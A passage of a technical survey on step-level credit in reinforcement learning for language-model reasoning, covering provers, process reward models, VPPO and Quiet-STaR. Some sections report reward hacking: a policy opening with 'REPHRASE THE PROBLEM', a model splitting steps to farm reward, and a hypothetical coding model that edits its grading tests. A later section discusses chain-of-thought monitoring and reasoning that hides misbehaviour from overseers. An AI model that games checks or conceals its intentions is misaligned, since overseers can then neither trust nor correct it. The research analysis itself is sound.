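The prover's effect on the training goal depends on whether a step is credited with later advantages as well as its own. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a policy which maximizes the sum of any prover's advantages also maximizes the outcome reward. The sum telescopes to $R - V^\mu(h_0)$, because the correctness of a complete response doesn't depend on the prover. Their theorem credits a step with everything that follows from it, including later advantages. Setlur and colleagues credit a step only with its own advantage under the prover, so no later terms cancel the prover's effect, and it can change the direction of training.

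Rewarding steps that help the prover can harm the policy. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step X and 40% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time after X and 90% after Y. If the prover's term has weight $\alpha = 1$, Y gets 0.5 more credit than X, although X is better for the policy.

A very strong prover gives almost no information about whether a step helps. It can solve the problem from anywhere, so it succeeds both before and after the step. The advantage is therefore zero whether the step merely restates the question, is useful, or contains a mistake the prover can correct. A very weak prover fails from everywhere, so the advantages are again zero. In both cases, only the outcome reward is left to guide training.

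Setlur and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. A single number, $\gamma$, controlled the prover's strength. The policy started at $\gamma = 5$, and only provers with $\gamma$ between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover at $\gamma = 10$, the policy reached 100% accuracy within 350 updates, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective.

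The paper calls a prover *complementary* if its advantages differ clearly between the steps the policy might write and don't conflict too much with the policy's own advantages. Its main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small, idealized update improves the policy. The bound has two terms: the variance of the prover's advantages and a measure of their agreement with the policy's.

As stated, the bound cannot be right. Consider a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts after either of two opening steps, and a prover that succeeds 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. The prover's advantages vary a great deal, so the theorem promises a sizeable improvement. But a small update changes the probability of each step only slightly, so it cannot do much for a success rate of 0.1%. The published proof reverses a sign partway through. Expanding the update directly for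 a small learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\text{improvement} \approx \eta \sum_h \big[\operatorname{Var}(A) + \alpha \operatorname{Cov}(A, A^\mu)\big]$$

The sum is over prefixes, weighted by how often the policy reaches them, and the variance and covariance are over the steps the policy might write next. The covariance is the correlation between the two sets of advantages multiplied by the standard deviation of each. A good prover therefore needs advantages that vary and agree with the policy's, so the idea of a complementary prover still holds. The corrected formula predicts less improvement for a policy that almost never succeeds. Any larger benefit has to build up over many updates, for example if the prover steers the policy towards openings the policy later learns to finish.

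One way to construct such a prover is to give the policy several attempts. This best-of-$K$ prover has the value $1-(1-V)^K$, the same formula as for best-of-$k$ rewards. As with those rewards, steps from the same prefix keep their order and only the gaps between them change:

| Policy's value before and after the step | Advantage, policy as prover | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
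| 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.12 | below 0.000001 |

With 32 attempts, the prover distinguishes steps well where the policy nearly always fails but is useless where the policy already does fairly well. The best number of attempts, $K$, therefore changes as the policy improves. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a good prover for each stage of training.

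### Process advantage verifiers

Sampling a prover's branches at every step of every response takes a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues instead trained a *process advantage verifier*, a network that predicts the prover's advantage from the text. They sampled solutions to MATH problems, estimated the value of each prefix from about 20 branches, and fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on more than 300,000 prefixes for each policy. The differences between the network's predicted values give the advantages, and the best-of-$K$ formula converts the predictions for a policy into those for a stronger prover.

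They first used these verifiers to search for answers with a model that had already been trained. In *beam search*, a program keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, samples several next steps for each, and keeps the best of the results. Earlier methods ranked the results by value. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which the program can keep only two unfinished solutions. Ranking by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a better prefix and its value is still higher.

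Suppose the harmful step lowers the value from 0.55 to 0.50 and the helpful one raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. If the program adds half the advantage to the value, the scores are 0.475 and 0.50, so it keeps the helpful step. That step still has a lower chance of success, so keeping it is useful only if a more varied set of prefixes leads to a better solution later. In the experiments, search with a best-of-4 prover was 8% to 10% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and picking one with a learned outcome scorer. Best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers did worse. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

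For reinforcement learning, they trained policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters, setting the weight $\alpha$ on the verifier's credit to 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger. Test accuracy rose during training by 11% for the smaller policy and 15% for the larger, and ended more than 7% above training on outcomes alone. Both policies matched outcome-only training with a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon surpassed it.

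These results show that a weak prover can help a stronger policy, but they don't show that it helps because its abilities differ from the policy's. The smaller policy started as the same fine-tuned model as the prover, with one further round of training on its own correct answers, so the two were nearly the same at first. The equivalence result implies that such a prover barely changes the direction of training. Some of the gain may come from the verifier's steadier credit. Responses were also limited to 512 tokens, far shorter than today's chains of thought.

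Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding steps with the prover's value instead of its advantage. The policy learned to begin every response with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to a wrong answer. Restating a problem leaves a strong prover's chance of success high, so it earns a large reward without making progress. In theory, this need not happen when a step gets credit only for itself, because subtracting the value before the step doesn't change which step is best. With a limited number of samples, however, training got stuck on the easy reward. When steps also get credit for later rewards, the objective itself is flawed. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where the policy that maximizes a prover's values falls short of the best possible policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. Advantages avoid this, but errors in a learned verifier can still cause a loss, and the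 bound on that loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Progress towards an immediate answer

A prover can also be the same model with less time to think. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits a chain of thought into *episodes*, which end when the model writes a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each episode, the program prompts the model that time is up and makes it answer immediately. An episode's progress is how much it changes the model's chance of answering correctly when stopped this way.

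They first used this measure to study a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses. On problems where the model wrote 6 to 10 episodes, each episode improved the model's chances of answering correctly. Where it wrote 41 to 45, further episodes often brought no improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy. Stopping earlier and taking the most common of several immediate answers worked better. Outcome rewards don't discourage unhelpful episodes, because a chain that eventually succeeds earns credit for every episode in it.

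The training method MRT adds a reward for progress to the outcome reward. In its reinforcement learning version, MRT cuts a response off after a random number of episodes and samples a group of branches from that point. Half of the branches continue reasoning and half answer immediately. MRT normalizes the rewards across the whole group, so the model also learns whether further reasoning was worthwhile.

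Using this prover gives more credit to reasoning that helps soon. An episode that sets up a system of equations may do little to improve an immediate guess, even if the policy would need those equations to solve the problem a few episodes later. The episode would get little progress credit, although it would still benefit from the outcome reward.

The gains in accuracy were modest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning averaged 54.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Further training with GRPO raised this to 55.0% and MRT raised it to 55.9%, while a length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. On another model of the same size, GRPO raised the average from 44.9% to 46.0% and MRT raised it to 47.1%. MRT's lead over GRPO is about one percentage point on each model, though Qu and colleagues describe its gains as two to three times GRPO's. The token savings were clearer,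 as GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy. MRT took more compute to train, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal compute. They also say it remains unclear whether an immediate answer is the best test of progress.

### Notes for a later attempt

The text that helps a later attempt need not be part of a solution. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, train one model to write *abstractions*, short notes on a problem that contain a useful technique, a lemma or a warning about a common mistake. A second model, the solver, reads the problem and the note and writes the solution. The note's reward is the solver's average success:

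$$r(x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sol}}(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z$ is the note, $y$ is the solution and $\pi_{\text{sol}}$ is the solver, which acts as the prover for the note. Subtracting the solver's success without a note would turn this reward into an advantage, but that success depends only on the problem, so subtracting it would just add another baseline.

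One problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The note gives a method, which is to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors, but not the result. The solver then counts the sets whose largest exponents match those of 2025.

The obvious way to earn the reward is to solve the problem and put the answer in the note. Qu and colleagues therefore instructed the note-writer not to reveal the solution and had another language model check for leaks. For the initial training notes, they also gave a model the note without the problem and confirmed that it never found the answer in 16 attempts. These checks are meant to catch notes that reveal the answer, but a note could still give away most of the solution by stating the decisive intermediate result.

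The reward also stops being informative if the solver always succeeds or always fails, as it does with very strong and very weak provers. A third risk is that the solver learns to ignore the notes. To prevent this, the program also trains it on problems without notes but gives those responses zero reward. A penalty keeps the solver close to its original behaviour on these problems, so it can improve its reward only by using a note.

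The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The scores with notes are averages over four notes per problem.

| Solver's training | AIME 2025, no note | AIME 2025, with note | AMC 2023, no note | AMC 2023, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.75 | 36.25 | 86.41 | 78.01 |
| DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 | 86.41 | 81.99 |
| RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 87.25 | 88.35 |

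Notes helped consistently only after the solver had learned to use them. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, they made the untrained solver considerably worse. Notes also improved results when many solutions were sampled. On AIME 2025, sampling 16 solutions for each of 16 notes produced at least one right answer for 71% of problems, compared with 65% for 256 solutions without notes.

The notes also helped OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger solver that had played no part in the reinforcement learning. It solved 80.4% of problems on the first attempt without notes and 85.8% with them. But the note-writer had first learned from notes that o4-mini had written, so it may have picked up a style that suits o4-mini.

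## Helpful steps, correct steps and process supervision

Branch credit measures whether a step raised the chance of a right answer, not whether the step is correct or whether an overseer would approve of it. In mathematics, a step with one of these properties usually has the other two, and researchers have often used one as a substitute for another.

### Where the three properties come apart

A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The table compares this step with two from the sum of the odd numbers and one in which a model chooses a sound method but often makes mistakes carrying it out.

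| Step | Correct? | Chance of success | Careful reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Odd numbers are the ones that 2 does not divide" | Yes | Unchanged | True but idle |
| "There are 50 pairs", which the model later corrects | No | Falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Wrong |
| Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | No | Rises to almost 1 | Wrong |
| Choosing a sound method that the model often bungles | Yes | Falls | Fine |

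Readers also make mistakes, so approval and correctness can differ. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by twelve open-weight models. They dropped about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. The first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

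The annotations also show that solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often when the problems are harder. The share with at least one error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These models are now old, but the trend held for all of them.

Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because correctness becomes ambiguous after it. If a model computes $x = 2$ where $x$ should be 3, the next line may follow logically but still rest on the wrong value. Scoring steps by how often later branches succeed avoids this ambiguity, since the chance of success is well defined after any prefix, even one that contains errors.

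### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of step feedback and answer feedback on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, which was either a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Even these human labels therefore depended on both a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right solution.

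Uesato and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, a network that predicts after each step whether the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts after each step whether the response will end in the right answer. It therefore estimates the value of the prefix, and it learns from a single branch per prefix. The outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a network learns to recognize a correct step more easily than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps can help produce a well-rated result.

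A model trained to imitate human-written solutions and a model trained only on whether its answers were right gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's. One of the second model's flawed solutions has the right arithmetic but includes the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". These reasoning error rates are rough. The 19.8% figure is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

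Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same on a much larger scale at OpenAI. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, written by a model based on GPT-4. The labels separate correct steps from useful ones:

- *Positive* steps are correct, easy to verify and make progress towards the solution.
- *Neutral* steps are correct and easy to verify but make no progress.
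- *Negative* steps are all the others.

The distinction mattered in an early phase, when annotators extended solutions one step at a time and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. The finished process reward model nevertheless selected solutions best without the distinction, when neutral steps counted as good and the scores of all steps were multiplied. This product estimates the probability that every step is correct.

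This model picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct one from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so these figures measure only how well solutions were selected.

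### Labels from branches

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels computed from branches. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is the value of the prefix that ends with the step. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight branches after each step, and their results gave the step either a soft or a hard label. The *soft label* is the share of branches that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any branch reaches it and 0 otherwise.

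If the prefix has value $V$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-V)^N$ for $N$ branches, the same formula as for best-of-k rewards. Suppose the model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time. The mistake is then labeled a good step 34% of the time with four branches, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. More branches therefore make the hard label a less reliable measure of correctness. Wang and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four branches and less accurate with more.

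The labels still worked for training. With rewards from a process reward model trained on hard labels, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With rewards from an outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary search to reduce the sampling. Its algorithm, OmegaPRM, takes a solution that may contain an error and samples branches from the midpoint. If any branch succeeds, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. A solution of 64 steps then needs branches at about six points instead of 64.

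This produced more than 1.5 million labels. Luo and colleagues trained a process reward model on them and used its scores to weight a vote among many solutions. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, although some of that gain comes from the voting.

The search assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. This assumption can fail for the solution that wrongly counts 50 pairs and ends at 5,000. If 40% of the branches that start just after the miscount reach the correct answer of 2,500, at least one of eight will almost certainly succeed. The program then looks for the error in later steps and labels the miscount as correct.

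### How well branch labels locate errors

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much the source of the labels matters. They had first trained a process reward model on labels from branches and found it disappointing. They then fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from people, from branches, and from a larger language model that judged each step.

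The table gives two scores for each. Error-finding is the ProcessBench score, which combines the network's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with its accuracy at finding no error in sound ones. Selection is the percentage of problems on which the network picked a right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Error-finding | Selection |
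|---|---|---|---|
| Branches, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Branches, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model, same data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The selection scores differ little, and all are below the 66.2% from a simple majority vote.

Branch labels worked well on easy problems but poorly on hard ones. On GSM8K, the network trained on the Qwen team's branches was better at finding errors than the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the branch-trained network located the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and reported errors in 45.6% of flawless ones. Branch labeling can explain both failures. A capable model recovers from some mistakes, so branches that start from a wrong step can still succeed, and the step is labeled correct.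 On a very hard problem, every branch may fail even after a correct step, which is then labeled wrong.

Solutions with wrong steps but right answers were the hardest case. The network trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of them on average, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a process reward model should evaluate the step just written, while branches estimate a value, which predicts what will happen later. In a side result that supports this, multiplying step scores to rate a whole solution worked well for networks trained on human labels, but for networks trained on branches, using only the last step's score worked better. Successive values all estimate the chance of the same event, so multiplying them counts that event many times.

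These results count against treating a high value as evidence that the reasoning is sound. VinePPO and tree methods are not affected, because they need values for training and do not use them to judge soundness.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the branches and the judging model agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 60% of the data. Networks trained on the remaining data found errors about as well as networks trained on all the judge's labels. The finished process reward models scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the team asked to criticize the solutions, scored 87.9.

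### Step feedback in 2026

Labels that locate errors remain valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduced a training method that raised an ordinary process reward model's error-finding score by 9.2%. But in the paper's results, the Qwen team's network, which had far more step labels, scored best overall, and a network trained on automatically generated substitutes for such labels scored very low.

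Another approach builds the link to the final answer into the scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a network to predict $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes a right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still on course after step $t$, and the reward for the step, are

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

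The rewards add up to $\log S_T$, where $S_T$ is the predicted chance that the complete response is right. This is potential-based shaping with $\log S_t$ as the potential. If the three steps of a solution have $h$ values of 0.02, 0.5 and 0, the rewards are −0.02, −0.69 and 0, and $S_T$ is 0.49.

In their reinforcement learning experiments, the rewards from earlier kinds of process reward model kept rising while accuracy fell. With the new rewards, training stayed stable and did about as well as training on checked answers. Since $h_t$ cannot be negative, no step can earn a positive reward, so the method penalizes steps that go wrong but cannot single out an insight. It also cannot represent a recovery, because $S_t$ never rises.

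Some researchers replace the learned judge with a mechanical check. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels for natural-language proofs on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model build programs from parts with declared types and checks each part against its declaration. The paper argues that a model can learn to exploit a learned step judge, a weakness that checking answers had removed. A type check is harder to exploit but covers less, since it can confirm that a step returns a number but not that the number is right.

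### Rewarding the steps before the first error

DeepSeek's researchers gave up on process reward models for large-scale training, partly because the policy exploited them. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses a process reward model only to find the first error in a response whose final answer is wrong. The steps before that error form the *good prefix*.

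Of 3,000 wrong responses collected during training, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also tested whether continuing from these prefixes helped the model solve problems. On 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the good prefixes of those failures. This comparison favours the prefixes, because the model got 32 further attempts from each one, or up to 1,024 per problem.

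During training, VPPO processes each group of responses as follows:

1. It gives every token of a right response a score of 1.
2. In a wrong response, it finds the first step that the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores below 0.8.
3. It gives the tokens before that step a score of 0.5 and all later tokens a score of 0.
4. It averages the scores within each response, then across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's score.

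Suppose one of four responses is right, and one of the wrong ones has a good prefix that covers 40% of its tokens. The other two are wrong from the start. Tokens in the right response score 1, those in the good prefix score 0.5, and all others score 0. The responses therefore average 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the group average is 0.3. After subtracting the group average, each token in the right response gets +0.7, each token in the good prefix gets +0.2, and all others get −0.3. GRPO would penalize the good prefix along with the rest of its response. If three of the four responses were right, the group average would be 0.8 and even the good prefix would get −0.3. For instruction-tuned models, Liu and colleagues raise such negative credit to zero.

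The model could exploit the first version by splitting its reasoning into many small steps. A mistake then affected a shorter stretch of text, so more tokens counted as part of the good prefix and earned reward. The number of steps grew substantially during training. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by withholding the reward from the last part of the good prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model numbers its steps.

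The table gives the average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The method in the third column adds the average step score to the reward for the whole response.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with average step score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The same network thus hurt training when its scores served directly as rewards and helped when it only located errors. But in the Qwen team's tests, it found the first error in only 68% of flawed solutions to MATH problems. VPPO's training problems also come from MATH, so VPPO probably puts the boundary in the wrong place fairly often.

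VPPO rewards correct steps whether or not they help. The idle remark about divisibility gets the same credit as the pairing if both come before the first error, whereas VinePPO gives the remark no credit. VPPO also penalizes a miscount only when the final answer is wrong. If the model corrects the miscount and reaches the right answer, every token gets the full reward, as in GRPO.

### When final answers cannot reveal a faulty step

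With enough data, final answers alone might show which steps are faulty. Jia and colleagues proved that, under common assumptions, learning from outcomes needs only polynomially more data than learning from step feedback. The proof requires the recorded responses to cover the situations that a better policy would reach. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies long chains, where the data needed for such coverage can grow exponentially.

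Compare a sound early step with a faulty one. Each later step makes their results more alike, because a sound beginning can still go wrong and a faulty one can still recover. In Emadi's model, the statistical difference shrinks by a factor $\eta$ at every step, so after $H-t$ further steps only a fraction $\eta^{H-t}$ of it is left. With $n$ responses, final answers can reveal a fault only if it lies within a certain number of steps of the end, roughly

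$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two steps are to begin with. With 10,000 responses, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, this critical horizon is 47 steps. Ten times as many responses would add only about 14. Sampling at a higher temperature shortens the horizon, because more varied continuations blur the difference faster.

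Sampling more responses in parallel helps less than it seems, because responses to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two is $\rho$, even an unlimited number gives no more information than $1/\rho$ independent responses, or ten if $\rho$ is 0.1. This cap does not limit VinePPO's estimate of a prefix's value, because branches from a fixed prefix are independent of each other given that prefix. But the fading signal still limits the estimate, since detecting an effect of 0.01 would take about 19,000 branches at each prefix, a hundred times as many as detecting an effect of 0.1.

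This limit matters much less for training than for judging whether a step is correct. If a fault in an early step hardly changes the chance of a right answer, the step should get hardly any branch credit, so an estimate near zero is accurate. But someone checking correctness could miss a serious error that the model usually repairs, because it barely affects the final answers.

Emadi also uses the theory to explain why value networks make such flat predictions. On this account, the data are uninformative, and flat predictions are the best possible response to them. The evidence only partly fits this explanation, because Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the networks' errors grew towards the end of a response, where the theory predicts the clearest signal.

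Even with accurate step labels, we still have to decide how to combine them. A chain of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be correct contains 99 correct steps on average, but the whole chain is correct only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Adding up step rewards therefore encourages chains that are mostly right, but a proof needs every step to be correct. Emadi suggests starting with the sum of the step rewards, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to their product.

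### Is branch credit a form of oversight?

VinePPO gives feedback on single steps, but its branch credit is outcome supervision at a finer resolution, because it scores each step by its results. Uesato and colleagues point out that an evaluator can either do this or judge the step itself. Researchers who study AI oversight usually reserve the term "process supervision" for rewarding reasoning that a person or a scoring model has examined and rated highly.

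The difference matters when a bad action produces a good score. Suppose a programming model can edit the tests that grade its code. The pass rate is 20% for branches started just before it decides to edit them and 100% for branches started just after. VinePPO therefore gives the decision a credit of +0.8, though a reviewer who read it would object. GRPO also rewards the decision, but VinePPO's branch credit is less noisy, so a model trained with it may learn to cheat sooner.

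Uesato and colleagues base their safety argument for process feedback on cases of this kind. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction has a reason to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If evaluators instead judge each action on its merits, an action's later effects on users do not increase its reward. Branch credit lacks this protection because it rewards a step for its later effects.

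Branch credit doesn't directly reward a model for making its reasoning look good, a property that oversight researchers value. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's chain of thought can expose an intention to misbehave. Pure outcome training rewards the reasoning text only for helping to produce a right answer, so the text may contain plans that the final output would not show. The same holds for VinePPO and TreeRL, because their rewards come entirely from checks on final answers. Neither method penalizes an alarming sentence as long as the branches after it succeed.

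A learned step scorer removes this property because it bases the reward on the text, so the model can raise its reward by changing its wording. This applies even to process advantage verifiers, which learn to predict the results of branches.

| Method | Source of a step's reward | Does a scorer read the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The response's final answer | No |
| VinePPO, TreeRL | Final answers of branches | No |
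| Process advantage verifier | Predicted results of branches, plus the final answer | Yes |
| VPPO | The final answer, plus the location of the first error | Yes, for wrong answers |
| Process reward model trained on human labels | Predicted human judgment of the step | Yes |

Korbak and colleagues say that shaping the reasoning directly might make the text reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Their examples include rewarding valid steps, shortening the reasoning, imposing a style and removing offensive content. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalizing particular thoughts can remove them from the text while the behaviour remains.

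Reasoning text may become hard to read even if developers do not reward or penalise it directly. Korbak and colleagues note that heavy outcome training may let it drift away from ordinary language, because the reward does not depend on clarity. Training the final output to please people may also change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. And if developers read chains of thought to find and fix exploitable tasks, they may end up favouring models whose exploits do not show in the text.

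Korbak and colleagues do not oppose all supervision of reasoning. They think it might make models reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less informative text in return for a large improvement in behaviour. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps people endorse has a safety benefit, because it should produce reasoning that people can follow. In their experiments it also improved accuracy. Their evidence comes from selecting solutions to mathematics problems, a task that involved no deliberate concealment.

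Step supervision can also work on tasks where a program cannot reliably check the final answer, which rules out branch credit. But it requires an evaluator who understands the work. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, engineers can reward a computer chip layout for its low power consumption and small area without knowing how to design one, but they would need detailed expertise to judge the individual design decisions.

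## How much the reasoning text tells a reader

Branch credit measures how much a step helps the model that continues the text. The text also needs to help anyone else who wants to use or check the reasoning. The *informativeness* of a reasoning text is how much it improves a reader's prediction of the answer or of later text. Several training methods reward informativeness directly.

### A gain in log-probability

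When the reader is a language model, a program can compute the probability that the reader gives to the right answer $a$, with and without the reasoning text $z$. The informativeness of $z$ for reader $r$ is

$$I_r(z) = \log p_r(a \mid c, z) - \log p_r(a \mid c, z_0)$$

Here $z_0$ is a baseline text, which can be empty, and $c$ is whatever else the reader sees, usually the question. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 with the baseline and 0.8 with the reasoning. The gain is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.02 to 0.08 gives the same gain, although the probability increases by only 0.06 instead of 0.6. A misleading text that lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.002 gives a gain of about −4.6.

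The gains from successive steps add up, as advantages do. If the reader is the policy and can finish the reasoning before it answers, the probability of the right answer is the value of the prefix, and the gain from step $i$ is $\log V(h_i) - \log V(h_{i-1})$. Ranking the possible next steps by informativeness then gives the same order as ranking them by branch credit, but with other readers the two orders can differ.

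The table gives invented figures for the solution to the sum of the odd numbers, without its last line.

| Reader | Sees the question? | Probability without the reasoning | Probability with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Strong model | Yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Weak model | No | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6.55 |

The same text helps the weak model a lot but barely helps the strong one, which hardly needs it. The gain is largest when the weak model isn't given the question, but much of that gain doesn't come from reasoning. A text that only repeated the question would raise this model's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, a gain of 5.30 in log probability. The same text would not help a model that already had the question. A figure for informativeness therefore means little unless we know which model reads the text and what else it is given.

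### Thoughts that predict the text that follows

An early method of this kind needed neither questions nor answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended STaR from problems with known answers to ordinary web pages. Their program works as follows:

1. After every token of a page, the model writes several short *thoughts*. Each thought can draw on the page up to that point but not on any other thought.
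2. The program gives the model the next few tokens of the page and computes how probable they are after each thought. A small additional network decides how much the thought changes the model's ordinary prediction.
3. The reward for a thought is the log-probability of those tokens minus the average over all thoughts at the same position.
4. The program makes thoughts with positive rewards more probable. It ignores those with negative rewards, which made training more stable but may bias it.

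If $x_{\leq j}$ is the page up to token $j$, $X$ is the next few tokens and $T_j$ is the thought, the reward is

$$r_j = \log p(X \mid x_{\leq j}, T_j) - \text{average of } \log p(X \mid x_{\leq j}, T) \text{ over the thoughts } T$$

In one example, a page about magnesium nitride breaks off after the words "can be". In its thought, the model starts writing the equation for making the compound from magnesium and nitrogen. This makes the page's next words, about heating the metal, easier to predict.

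Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on mathematical web pages. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, without any training on either task. Thoughts made little difference to most tokens and helped mainly with those that were hard to predict. Some useful thoughts resembled drafts of the next words.

Like branch credit, Quiet-STaR scores text by what becomes more likely afterwards and compares alternatives from the same prefix. Quiet-STaR is given the future text, so it can compute that text's probability directly, whereas branch credit has to sample the future, which adds noise. But branch credit accepts every route to the right answer, while Quiet-STaR rewards a thought only for predicting the words in the given text. A thought that leads to an equally good sentence with different wording therefore gets little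 reward, and one that predicts a false statement is rewarded if the text contains it. Quiet-STaR also gives each thought a single credit, which doesn't show which part of the thought helped.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, developed the idea further at the chip company NVIDIA. Their reward compares the prediction after a thought with a prediction made without one:

$$r_j = \log p(x_{j+1} \mid x_{\leq j}, T_j) - \log \bar p(x_{j+1} \mid x_{\leq j})$$

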